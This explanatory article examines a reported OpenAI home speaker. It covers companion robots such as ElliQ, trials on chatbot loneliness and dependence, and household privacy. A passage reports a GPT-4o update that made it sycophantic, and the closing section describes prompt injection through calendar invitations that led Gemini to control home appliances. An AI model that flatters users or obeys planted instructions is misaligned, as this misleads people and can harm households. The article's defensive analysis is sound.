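The size of the benefit depends heavily on what the robot is compared with. *Social robots*, a meta-analysis of learning, found that robots beat virtual interfaces by 0.20 standard deviations, usually considered a small effect, and beat no teaching activity at all by 0.75. An ordinary smart speaker is also a physical object in the room, so this research supports an Echo nearly as well as it supports OpenAI's device. Any extra advantage would have to come from movement or one of the other cues.

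### ElliQ, the closest existing product

Quiroz-Gutierrez says OpenAI's device could resemble ElliQ, a desk companion for older people that the Israeli company Intuition Robotics launched commercially in 2022. ElliQ looks like a small lamp, and its upper part swivels towards the user and lights up during conversation. It plays music and games, makes video calls, gives health reminders and asks about its owner's wellbeing. It starts conversations several times a day, using a camera and a microphone to time them, and adapts its suggestions to the owner's habits. Unlike the reported OpenAI device, ElliQ has a touchscreen and stays in one place.

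It therefore has all four cues. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, Dena Divelbiss, 63, says that ElliQ asks how she slept and remembers that her cat's name is Una, neither of which involves a motor.

*ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) is the main published evaluation. Fifteen programmes run by healthcare and ageing organisations in the United States and Canada had given ElliQ to older people. Of 278 users approached, 173 answered a survey. Eighty per cent agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot, 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people.

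The survey had no control group, and its design favoured positive answers. It left out anyone who had used the robot for less than 30 days, and the people who responded had been more active users than those who did not. ElliQ itself asked the questions, and someone who thinks of the robot as a friend may not want to tell it that it hasn't helped.

The older people paid nothing for the service, and some of the programmes paid for it. Intuition Robotics had a direct interest in the results. It ran the survey, and Dor Skuler, whom Fortune (2023) identifies as the company's chief executive and co-founder, co-wrote the paper.

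A more impressive number often appears in publicity. The New York State Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among 107 users, and *'She Makes Me Laugh'* (Small, 2026) repeated the figure as if ElliQ made people 95% less lonely. It is much more likely to be the share of users who reported any improvement, because the company behind ElliQ says on its blog that the robot reduced loneliness for 95.9% of 173 survey respondents. Only 80% of them agreed or strongly agreed, so the company presumably counted milder answers too.

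A randomised trial would be more informative. Baycrest, a Canadian centre for the care of older people, registered one comparing ElliQ users with people on a waiting list, according to the trial listing on Veeva, and MedPath lists it as completed. Broadbent and colleagues still wrote in 2024 that the field needed randomised trials. Broadbent told The Robot Report that the next one should give half the participants ElliQ and the other half "something else", which would be a harder test than a waiting list. If the other half got a motionless speaker with the same software, the trial would also come close to showing whether moving parts make a speaker feel like a companion.

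Trials of other robots suggest that ElliQ's reported benefits are at least plausible. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), a randomised trial in Japan, concluded that social robots can reduce loneliness among older people living in the community.

### From first impressions to months of use

People often enjoy a new device partly because it is new, and use it less once they are accustomed to it. Researchers call this the novelty effect. One person who rated Apple's lamp expected this to happen with expressive movement, saying it might be fine the first time but would soon become a delay.

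Ostrowski and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite research in which first impressions of a robot persisted and early differences in use between robots and smart speakers stayed the same for weeks. Respondents to the ElliQ survey had used the robot for longer, about seven months on average. But people who quickly tired of it could not take part, and Intuition Robotics updates the software every three to four weeks. New games and topics may have kept people interested after they stopped noticing the robot's swivelling.

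Studies of robots with newer language models are mostly short or small. *ELLA* (2026) tested a storytelling robot for young children over eight days at home, and says that this reveals little about longer-term engagement. *Introducing M* (2026), which describes the same robot's hardware, reports 14 hours of interaction data from ten homes, or roughly ten minutes per home per day. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* (Nagata, Satake and colleagues, 2026) lasted much longer but followed only five people, all older psychiatric or memory patients.

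Better conversation may not be enough to make a robot a better companion. *Large language model-supported companion robots for loneliness in older people* (Satake, 2026) tested one such robot with older people in Britain and Japan. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* (Zhang and Qin, 2026) reports that participants liked the idea of companionship but complained about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation. A later version running GPT-4o replied faster and sounded more natural, yet its companionship scores hardly changed. This is a discouraging precedent for OpenAI, because GPT-Live also improves speed and turn-taking.

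A device may also provide some company without moving. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* describes a study in which people aged 75 and over reported significantly less loneliness after using an Amazon Echo. Zhang and Qin report a similar association among frequent smart-speaker users in a study of 291 older people living alone. Neither study included a moving device for comparison, so the results don't show that movement is useless. A newer project has put language-model software on Echo Dots in older people's flats, but *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes it as at an early stage.

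There is even less evidence about the effects on families. *Supporting Family-School Partnerships with Robot-Facilitated Home-Based Activities* (2026) acknowledges that researchers do not yet understand how conversational robots affect families in the long term.

### When lifelike motion annoys or misleads

Some people dislike the movement. Participants in the Apple study complained about exaggerated gestures, motor noise and movement for no apparent reason, and the older ones (the oldest was 51) were less keen on the expressive lamp. But one person found the functional lamp "kinda creepy" because it stayed still during conversation and seemed to stare.

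ElliQ surprised or annoyed some users by speaking first. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found the robot's proactive features rude, intrusive or patronising. OpenAI is reportedly designing for busy people, who may have less patience for small talk than ElliQ's users, many of whom live alone.

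Lifelike movement can also make a machine seem more competent than it is. Ostrowski and colleagues chose tasks that all their devices could perform, yet families judged Jibo the most competent. In a device that changes bookings and sends emails, the same effect could discourage an owner from checking its work.

A body can also affect how people judge requests and motives. *The effect of anime character's facial expressions and eye blinking* describes an experiment in which people were more willing to carry out unusual requests from a robot in the room than from one on a screen. In another experiment, people judged a selfish agent less harshly when it had a body. These findings matter if a companion recommends products. The attachment it encourages may carry its own risks, as attachment to chatbots has.

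Gestures can also mislead people about the hardware. One participant dismissed the apparent glance of Apple's lamp at some notes as fake because they thought the lamp's head had no camera, though it did. The opposite mistake could be more serious in a home. If part of OpenAI's speaker turned away while its camera still covered the room, people might reasonably assume they were off camera.

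## Would living with it ease loneliness or create dependence?

Nobody outside OpenAI has reported studying the device. The closest evidence on its possible effects on users comes from research on chatbots, including ChatGPT, and on a few companion robots. Some of these studies show that talking to an AI companion can make people feel less lonely, while others show signs of emotional dependence. One product could have both effects, even on the same person. Emotional dependence here means relying on an AI system for comfort or company so much that it harms the user or displaces other relationships.

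### Company for people who lack it

Someone who lives alone and rarely goes out may spend whole days without speaking to anybody. A speaker could talk with them in the middle of the night, when few friends are available, though a friend would be better company. A device that needs no typing or screen could also suit people with poor eyesight or stiff hands, who may find a phone app hard to use. Most of the older people who answered the ElliQ survey said they felt less lonely with the robot.

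Experiments with companion apps had similar results. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that talking to an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos or doing nothing did not help. In another experiment lasting a week, loneliness fell most on the first day and the improvement then held fairly steady. The benefit came largely from feeling heard, and less from how well the chatbot performed. GPT-Live could help people feel heard because it is less likely than older voice assistants to cut them off.

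The study closest to OpenAI's device involved 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot for two months. Zhang and Qin report that loneliness, isolation and depression improved more in the robot group than in the control group. In interviews, participants said the robot restored their daily routine and kept them company. Loneliness also declined in a New York pilot in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot (Fortune, 2026), but the chatbot may not have caused the decline.

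The benefit looks smaller when chatbots are compared with people. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned 296 first-term university students to spend two weeks texting a fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) raises two objections to what appears to be the same study. The paired students had met briefly in person beforehand, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations, whereas OpenAI's device presumably would.

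*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), another randomised study, found no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health compared with a control group. The short-term relief is therefore better established than any lasting benefit. A student with hundreds of potential friends nearby also has less to gain from a chatbot companion than a housebound widower does.

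### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the most relevant trial, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI gave participants ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use the accounts for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) analyses the 981 people who completed it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, making nine groups of about 109 people each. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use.

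On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 39% stayed, and those who dropped out may have reacted differently.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) includes an early summary of a randomized trial. Among people who used ChatGPT for equal amounts of time, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But participants chose how long to talk, so comparing them at equal times partly undoes the random assignment. The trial's revised abstract, from October 2025, reports no significant effect of voice, text or topic on any of the four outcomes.

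Most clearly, people who chose to use ChatGPT more ended up worse off, whichever group they were in. The heaviest tenth of users came most often from the group with the engaging voice and no set topic, which is also the closest match to how someone would use a talking companion at home.

Phang and colleagues also studied ordinary ChatGPT use. They collected 4,076 survey responses and ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for signs such as affection or requests for emotional support. Among about 6,000 heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, most people rarely or never showed most of these signs, but for a few, some signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. An average across all owners of a home device could therefore look harmless even if a small group became deeply attached.

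### Wanting it more while liking it less

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested whether a chatbot's warmth itself creates attachment. The researchers used a "steering vector", which adjusts a model's internal activity to change its behaviour by a controlled amount. The model was cold and formal at a setting of −1, while at +1 it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and said it wanted to build a relationship. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

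At first, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had talked to the warmer models reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this gap widened over the month. They were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Psychologists distinguish between liking something and wanting it, and people who are dependent on something can keep wanting it after they have stopped liking it.

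About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm model instead of a cold one, one more develops this pattern. If the warm model also discusses emotional subjects, it is one more for every 11. Warmth did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

These are early signs, not diagnoses. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and a little sadness at a parting is normal. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence does not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

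Attachment peaked at a setting of +0.5, because very warm models put people off, and Kirk and colleagues place the median model released in 2025 at +0.28. A company that only wants a friendly assistant could therefore end up near the most habit-forming level by accident. But participants rated warm and cold models equally helpful, so if OpenAI mainly wants a productivity computer, it would lose little by making the device less friendly.

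### Does heavy use cause loneliness?

If a survey found that people who talk to their speaker for two hours a day are lonelier than people who use it for two minutes, it would not show why. The long conversations may have replaced time with friends. Lonely people may talk to the speaker more because they have nobody else. Or something else, such as a bereavement or a move to a new city, may have increased both. The same three explanations could account for the pattern among heavy users in the MIT trial, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use.

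Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, surveying them four times (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). When people's use of social chatbots rose, their loneliness tended to rise later, but only on a single-question measure. On a broader measure, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn suspect that loneliness and chatbot use increase each other, but they urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

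For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who remained heavily engaged spent less time with other people in person and had lower well-being. However, the statistical links were weak, and because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, it cannot show that the chatbot use came first. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the wider literature, reports that dependence and displacement of human contact have been documented in some groups but not yet measured across the population.

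*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI use affects loneliness by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group's loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group's, a very small effect. People in the two-week group also saw others in person more often, and some asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked ChatGPT. The groups did not differ significantly in emotional state.

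Participants knew they were giving up AI, and the researchers paid them to do it, so their expectations may have affected their answers. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks later, but only 442 people completed that follow-up. Even so, this is the most worrying result for an assistant marketed as useful, because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. People could ask the speaker how long to roast a chicken instead of calling their mother, even if they don't think of it as a friend.

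### What happened with GPT-4o

OpenAI has already seen users become attached to one of its products: GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. The company's safety researchers warned about attachment in the model's August 2024 safety report, writing that early testers had used language suggesting a bond with it, according to *OpenAI safety researchers warn of GPT-4o's emotional impact* (2024).

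In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o strikingly sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them regardless of merit. People posted examples of it praising obviously bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said that it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check.

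Such ratings are risky because many people enjoy flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. In another part of the research, people who had used a sycophantic chatbot reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. A company that chose a personality by asking users what they liked after one conversation would tend to pick the sycophantic one.

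The second episode came that August, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users described the loss as they would the death of a friend. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The reaction was partly foreseeable, because in a November 2024 survey, Phang and colleagues had found that heavy voice users were slightly more distressed than others by changes to the model's voice or personality.

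A home device could make such a change more disturbing because it would look the same as it had the day before but talk like somebody else. Owners might get used to this, as people get used to software updates, though few people have had an update change something they treat as a companion.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. That would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users the company reported at the time. The estimate depends on how OpenAI defines attachment, and it could miss attached users whose messages don't show it, such as someone who talks to ChatGPT about football every evening.

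### What OpenAI tests for now

OpenAI responded with new training and new tests. It worked with more than 90 physicians and announced a group of outside advisers. Munmun De Choudhury, a member of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, disclosed that role in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a paper on the risks of AI companionship. In an October 2025 update, the company trained ChatGPT's default model to discourage users from becoming exclusively attached to it, as Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reported. By then, more than 170 experts had contributed to the work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

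To measure progress, OpenAI gives a model prompts from emotionally dependent users, and a second model judges whether the answers comply with company policy. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 scored 0.507, meaning only about half of its answers passed. The October version scored 0.976. In August, OpenAI had called GPT-5 a meaningful improvement in avoiding unhealthy reliance. That may well have been true compared with GPT-4o, but GPT-5 still had much more room for improvement than the announcement suggested.

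OpenAI has run similar tests on GPT-Live. It reports that the main model scored 0.91 for handling emotional reliance safely on artificial prompts, up from 0.72 for Advanced Voice Mode. On prompts taken from real voice conversations, the model scored 0.82, against 0.88 for the older system, a difference that was not statistically significant. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the 0.82 score does not mean that 18% of ordinary answers are unsafe.

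The real conversations are the better guide to life with a companion. OpenAI says they include longer histories, more ambiguity and users who keep pushing the model towards unsafe answers. In that test, emotional reliance was the lowest of the six category scores for both the main model and the smaller model that free users get, which scored 0.78. The main GPT-Live model's score for refusing to help with wrongdoing rose from 0.74 to 0.97, but OpenAI has made no comparable progress on reliance in realistic conversations.

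These tests grade individual answers, so a model could pass all of them and still leave its owner lonelier after a year by being available all the time. The tests also cover only the voice models. Dots run on a different model and can message their owners between conversations, so a good score for GPT-Live would not show that a Dot leaves people alone when it should.

When GPT-Live detects a risky conversation, it can interrupt, play a spoken safety message, end the call or show sources of help in text. The last of these would also need redesigning for a speaker without a screen, which would have to read a helpline number aloud, possibly in front of the family, or send it to a phone.

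### What changes when it lives in the house

In the trials, people had to open an app or a web page to talk to the AI. A speaker on the kitchen table removes that step, so conversation could add up quickly. Ten one-minute exchanges a day would total 280 minutes over four weeks, twice the 140 minutes that the MIT trial required over the same period.

The device would start some of those exchanges. In existing studies, heavy use partly reflects what users want, which makes it hard to interpret. A proactive assistant would increase use among people who had not sought more company from it. That would do little harm if loneliness leads to heavy use and not the reverse. But if heavy use makes people lonelier, a device that speaks first could spread the problem beyond people already inclined to depend on AI.

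Sharing a home may also offer some protection. Fang and colleagues found that people disclosed more about themselves in text than by voice, and suggest that typing feels more private. Few people will talk to a speaker about their marriage when their spouse can hear. People who live alone don't have that restraint, so those who stand to gain most from the device's company are also the most exposed to dependence.

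The effect on children is harder to predict because the large trials described here studied adults. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites another survey, of 1,060 teenagers, in which 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. Unlike teenagers who seek out a chatbot, a four-year-old could grow up with a talking device that a parent bought to manage the calendar. Lawsuits over alleged harm to young chatbot users give OpenAI another reason to study the effect on children before it sells the device to families.

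Guests have even less choice, since they may not know that the device can join in. If it interrupted a difficult conversation between two friends, it would directly displace human company. It could also help people spend time together, for example by running a quiz for everyone at the table.

### Calmer than a phone?

Ive and Altman present their hardware as a remedy for some of the harm phones do. Altman's image of a cabin by a lake fits this aim. Ive said in October 2025 that he wanted such devices to make people happier, more peaceful and less disconnected. The idea dates back to at least the 1990s, when researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto used the term "calm technology" for devices that stay at the edge of people's attention until needed.

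The argument is somewhat persuasive. Someone who picks up a phone to check a train time may still be scrolling through videos twenty minutes later, and a screenless speaker has nothing to scroll. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, about 9% of the people who described how their social lives had changed mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions because they used their devices less. A good speaker might provide some of that benefit without requiring anyone to give up AI.

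Critics can reply that phones hold people's attention through more than their screens. Valeria Pfeifer, a psychologist at the University of Missouri–Kansas City, told the Association for Psychological Science that chatbots combine the flaws of typed conversation with an agreeable manner that reduces vulnerability and risk. A voice device would fix the flaws of typing but not the agreeable manner. The British trial also suggests that a companion can become harder to give up even as it becomes less exciting, so a quiet device may still be hard to do without.

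The reported design also conflicts with the calm ideal, because a device meant to stay at the edge of attention would not normally start conversations or move its parts to seem alive. Nothing published shows that OpenAI is tuning the speaker to maximise the time people spend with it. But OpenAI sells subscriptions, and customers who would miss the device are less likely to cancel, so the company could profit from attachment even if no engineer set out to create it.

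OpenAI could reduce the risk by giving the device a friendly but businesslike default personality that doesn't claim feelings or hint that it will miss its owner, an approach the research on warmth supports. The device could speak first only about urgent practical matters, such as Ana's delayed flight, and leave small talk to its owner. It could stay silent when it detects several people talking, unless someone addresses it. When an owner sounds lonely, it could offer to ring a friend before offering to chat.

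The GPT-4o episode suggests further precautions. OpenAI could warn owners before changing the device's voice or personality and let them keep the old one for a while. It could also judge new versions by how owners are doing after several months rather than by which version they prefer after ten minutes.

A trial could test the riskiest feature, the device's ability to start conversations. Half of the volunteer households could get the finished device, and the other half could get one that is identical except that it never speaks first. Researchers could then compare the two groups' loneliness, time spent with other people, and distress when the device is taken away. The trial would need to include people who live alone and families with children, and to last long enough for the novelty to wear off. Independent researchers should run it, since OpenAI would have an interest in the result.

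## What would it learn about a household, and who could get at it?

The device would need detailed information about the people around it to tell Ana about a delayed flight at the right moment, or to guess that a lonely owner would welcome a chat. *OpenAI's First AI Device Could Be a Smart Speaker* (Ticong, 2026) repeats The Information's account of a system that recognises objects in view, follows nearby conversations and offers suggestions based on both. Such a system would have to process conversations that weren't addressed to it.

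OpenAI has not published privacy terms for the device. Its rules for ChatGPT are the best available guide, but it wrote them for apps that people open on purpose.

### From the room to OpenAI's servers

The table sets out the current rules for personal accounts. They come mainly from two OpenAI help pages, *ChatGPT Voice* and *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, and from OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), dated 18 May. The "general setting" is a switch called "Improve the model for everyone". OpenAI may train its models on personal users' content unless they opt out.

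| Data | Likely source | What OpenAI keeps now | Use in training now | Unknown for the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Microphones | Audio clips for 30 days; transcripts until the user deletes the chat | Transcripts if the general setting is on; audio only if the user also chooses to share it | Whether it would keep sound from outside a conversation |
| Video | Camera | Clips for 30 days | Only if the user chooses to share it | When the camera would run and whether images would leave the device |
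| Faces | Camera and recognition software | No rule specific to a home device | No rule specific to a home device | Whether the feature still exists and where face data would be stored |
| Routines | Inferred from everything else | Memories, until the user deletes them | Memories, if the general setting is on | Whether sensor readings would become memories |
| Email and calendar | Connected apps | Anything that has entered chats or memory, even after the user disconnects the app | Eligible content if the general setting is on; some sources are exempt | Whether the device would work well without an inbox |
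| Purchases | Dots or a stored payment card | Transaction records, for accounting and disputes | Conversations about the purchase, if the general setting is on | How it would check who was buying |

The rules for video cover Advanced Voice Mode, which OpenAI will retire on 11 December 2026. Its replacement, GPT-Live, does not accept video, so OpenAI would need new rules for a camera that stands in a living room all day.

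Audio clips expire, but the transcripts remain. OpenAI warns that the transcripts are not verbatim, especially when people talk over each other. A transcript with only two speakers, user and assistant, might also attribute a guest's remark to the owner.

Face recognition usually works by turning a face into a list of numbers and comparing that list with a stored one. The device could do this without sending a picture anywhere. But a feature meant to recognize Ana, the owner, would also have to process every visitor's face to determine that it isn't hers.

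A model can infer a household's routines without a sensor dedicated to tracking them. If the kitchen is noisy at seven on weekdays and the calendar shows a fortnight in Portugal, it can work out when the house will be empty. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital-rights group, similarly told The Record that the information ChatGPT gets from financial accounts can reveal a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships, even without full account numbers. Shetty also noted that OpenAI had not addressed whether it might eventually use this data for advertising. OpenAI already personalises advertisements for users of its Free and Go plans, subject to their settings, so it would have to decide whether conversations at the dinner table could influence those advertisements.

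ChatGPT's memory feature can make what it learns about a household hard to erase. Suppose Ana's sister mentions in the kitchen that she is pregnant while Ana has a voice session open. ChatGPT might save the pregnancy as a memory. If Ana later deletes the chat, the memory could remain, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. Telling ChatGPT not to mention the pregnancy again would not delete the memory either.

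A Dot might hold another copy. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that users "currently cannot view, delete, or directly modify individual dot memories". Turning off ChatGPT's memory stops the sharing between ChatGPT and the Dot, but the Dot keeps what it already has. Weeks later, the speaker might suggest a baby present in front of relatives who had not heard the news.

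### Listening by mistake

Ana opened that session herself, but smart speakers also start recording by accident when something sounds like their wake word. For *When Speakers Are All Ears*, published in 2020, Daniel Dubois and colleagues at Northeastern University and Imperial College London played popular smart speakers the same 134 hours of television programmes twice. In some cases, the speakers activated by mistake 0.95 times an hour, or 1.43 times for every 10,000 words. For some devices, a tenth of these activations lasted at least ten seconds.

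At 0.95 mistaken activations an hour, four hours of television every evening would cause about 27 a week. The researchers found no evidence that the speakers were recording constantly. Most mistaken activations would capture nothing of interest, but ten seconds is long enough for someone to read out a card number or name an illness.

A mistake could last longer with GPT-Live. An ordinary smart speaker usually stops after one request, but a ChatGPT voice conversation running in the background on a phone continues until the user ends it, closes the app or reaches the usage limit, which is three hours in any 24 for Plus subscribers. OpenAI would presumably give a home device a much shorter cut-off, but the cut-off would have to allow for people who pause to think.

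OpenAI also says that GPT-Live is designed mainly for one-to-one conversation and may respond when people are talking to each other. Such an interruption would be annoying, but it would reveal that the microphones were on, which people couldn't tell from a model trained to stay silent.

The 2020 figures apply only to devices that wait for a wake word. If OpenAI's device also started sessions when its camera detected somebody, something like a dog or a person on television could start one by mistake, and nobody has published a rate for those false alarms.

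### People who never agreed

Unlike an owner, Ana's sister can't read the terms, change the settings or delete recordings, and she may not know that any recordings exist. OpenAI applies an account's choice about sharing audio for training to every device where that account is logged in. If the speaker worked the same way, Ana could agree once on her phone and share the voices of everyone who later spoke in her living room.

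Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* examines OpenAI's early assurance to users of its agents that "you're always in control". When several people share a home, only one of them can always be in control of the device.

A partner who lives with the device might agree to it but still not want every question they ask to appear in the owner's chat history. In an unhappy or abusive relationship, the person most likely to misuse the recordings may be the owner, who needs no hacking skills to access them.

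Children are a harder case for OpenAI. It states in its privacy policy that its services are not intended for children under 13 and that it does not knowingly collect their data, and Dots are for adults only. An app can ask for a date of birth, but a speaker in a family kitchen will hear young children regardless of its terms. OpenAI would have to either ignore children's voices, which first requires recognising them, or offer a service for families and get parents' permission.

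Domestic workers may know about the device and still have little choice. For *Bystanders' Privacy*, published in 2020, Julia Bernd, Ruba Abu-Salma and Alisa Frik interviewed about 25 nannies on cameras and other smart devices in their employers' homes. A nanny depends on the device's owner for wages, so she can't freely answer a question such as "Do you mind the camera?"

Smart speaker owners often care about other people's privacy but do little to protect it. In 2019, Nathan Malkin and colleagues published a survey of 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers that used real recordings from their devices. The owners were more protective of recordings of children and guests than of recordings of themselves. Yet almost half did not know that the companies kept recordings permanently and that owners could review them. Only about a quarter had reviewed any, and very few had deleted one, so visitors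 usually can't rely on their hosts to delete recordings of them.

The device would also collect information about people who never enter the house. Ana's Dot reads her inbox, which includes emails from everyone who writes to her. A friend who emails her about a divorce has not agreed to share that with OpenAI.

### OpenAI and the courts

If a user chooses to share audio or video clips, OpenAI says its staff may review them, for instance to understand where ChatGPT misheard something. OpenAI tries to reduce the personal information in a clip before using it for training. Once it has separated a clip from the account, the user cannot withdraw it. Ticong recalls that Amazon and Google faced criticism after reports that human reviewers had listened to recordings from their assistants. OpenAI's separate opt-in for audio is a clear improvement on collecting recordings without asking, but the company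 still monitors content for fraud, illegal activity and misuse when users don't opt in.

Courts and police can demand data too. OpenAI may disclose personal data to comply with a legal obligation, protect its own rights, prevent fraud or protect people's safety. It normally removes anything a user deletes within 30 days, unless it keeps the data for security or legal reasons.

One of these exceptions became important in 2025, during The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper wanted evidence of what ChatGPT told its users. On 13 May, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had chosen to erase, although those users weren't involved in the lawsuit.

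OpenAI challenged the order and told users that it was storing the data separately, that only a small, audited legal and security team could access it, and that it would not automatically share it with the newspaper. Its duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. That November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the decision in January 2026. These conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, not the deleted chats OpenAI had been ordered to keep.

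The episode shows that a promise to delete chats within 30 days holds only as long as no court orders otherwise, though it does not mean that the newspaper's lawyers read everybody's deleted chats. A home device's logs could contain an argument between spouses or a child's voice. They would also be harder to anonymise, because a voice can identify the speaker even with every name removed from the transcript. Not recording conversations is the most reliable protection against such an order.

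### Thieves and hidden instructions

A thief who took over the owner's account could get transcripts, memories and connected email at once. The thief might also see into the house if the device let its owner view the camera from a phone, though no report mentions this feature. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* describes an "Advanced Account Security" option for individuals, with stricter sign-in and recovery. Users can also lock chats with a PIN, according to the *ChatGPT* help index, but that would not lock the connected inbox.

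Such a small, portable speaker would be easy to steal. How much a thief would learn depends on what data the speaker stores and whether it encrypts that data. Owners would need a way to sign the speaker out of their accounts remotely. A visitor left alone with an unlocked speaker could also ask it about the owner's appointments.

An attacker could also work remotely through prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text or sound that an AI system takes in, so that the system follows them. This works because a language model processes its owner's requests and a stranger's email in the same way, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from information.

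*Invitation Is All You Need*, a 2025 paper by Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair, demonstrated this in a home with Google's Gemini assistant. The researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations, which caused Gemini to operate lights, window shutters and a boiler after its user made ordinary requests. They rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical risk. They had warned Google, which added defences that they judged to have reduced the risk considerably.

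This was a controlled demonstration against another company's product, but OpenAI's device would reportedly also read messages from strangers and control household appliances. A camera and an open microphone would give attackers more ways to send it instructions, such as a printed notice or a voice on the radio.

OpenAI accepts that it has not solved the problem, and says that confirmations, monitoring and user supervision do not eliminate all risks from ChatGPT agent, a predecessor of Dots. When that agent launched in 2025, Altman advised against using it for important tasks or with a lot of personal information, according to The Decoder. He gave the example of a malicious message tricking an agent that has free access to someone's email. Since 2 December 2026, Dots have been able to sign in to websites with their owners' saved passwords, once the owner approves. Xcelcor points out that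 the approval covers the login and not each visit, so a Dot stays signed in until the session expires. OpenAI says that a password from 1Password, a password manager, never reaches the model. However, a tricked Dot could still act in an account it is already signed in to.

### What protection would cost

The strongest protection is to keep data on the device. A small chip could detect the wake word, notice movement and compare faces, then discard the sound and images. But a battery-powered puck has little room for models like those behind GPT-Live and Dots. Forlini and Herrera report that technology companies are still working out how to run AI mostly on local hardware. OpenAI could keep more data at home by accepting a less capable assistant, a shorter battery life or a higher price. Even then, the owner's email would remain in the cloud, where the Dot works.

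A shutter over the lens is cheap, and anyone in the room can see whether it is closed. A switch that cuts power to the microphones is nearly as good if people can tell from its position what it does. In 2020, Imtiaz Ahmad and colleagues interviewed 19 people about being near other people's smart devices and argued for physical controls of this kind, because bystanders cannot tell whether a device "turned off" in software has stopped recording. The disadvantage for OpenAI is that the device cannot be proactive with its lens covered and microphones off, and an owner who closes the shutter for a party may leave it closed for a month.

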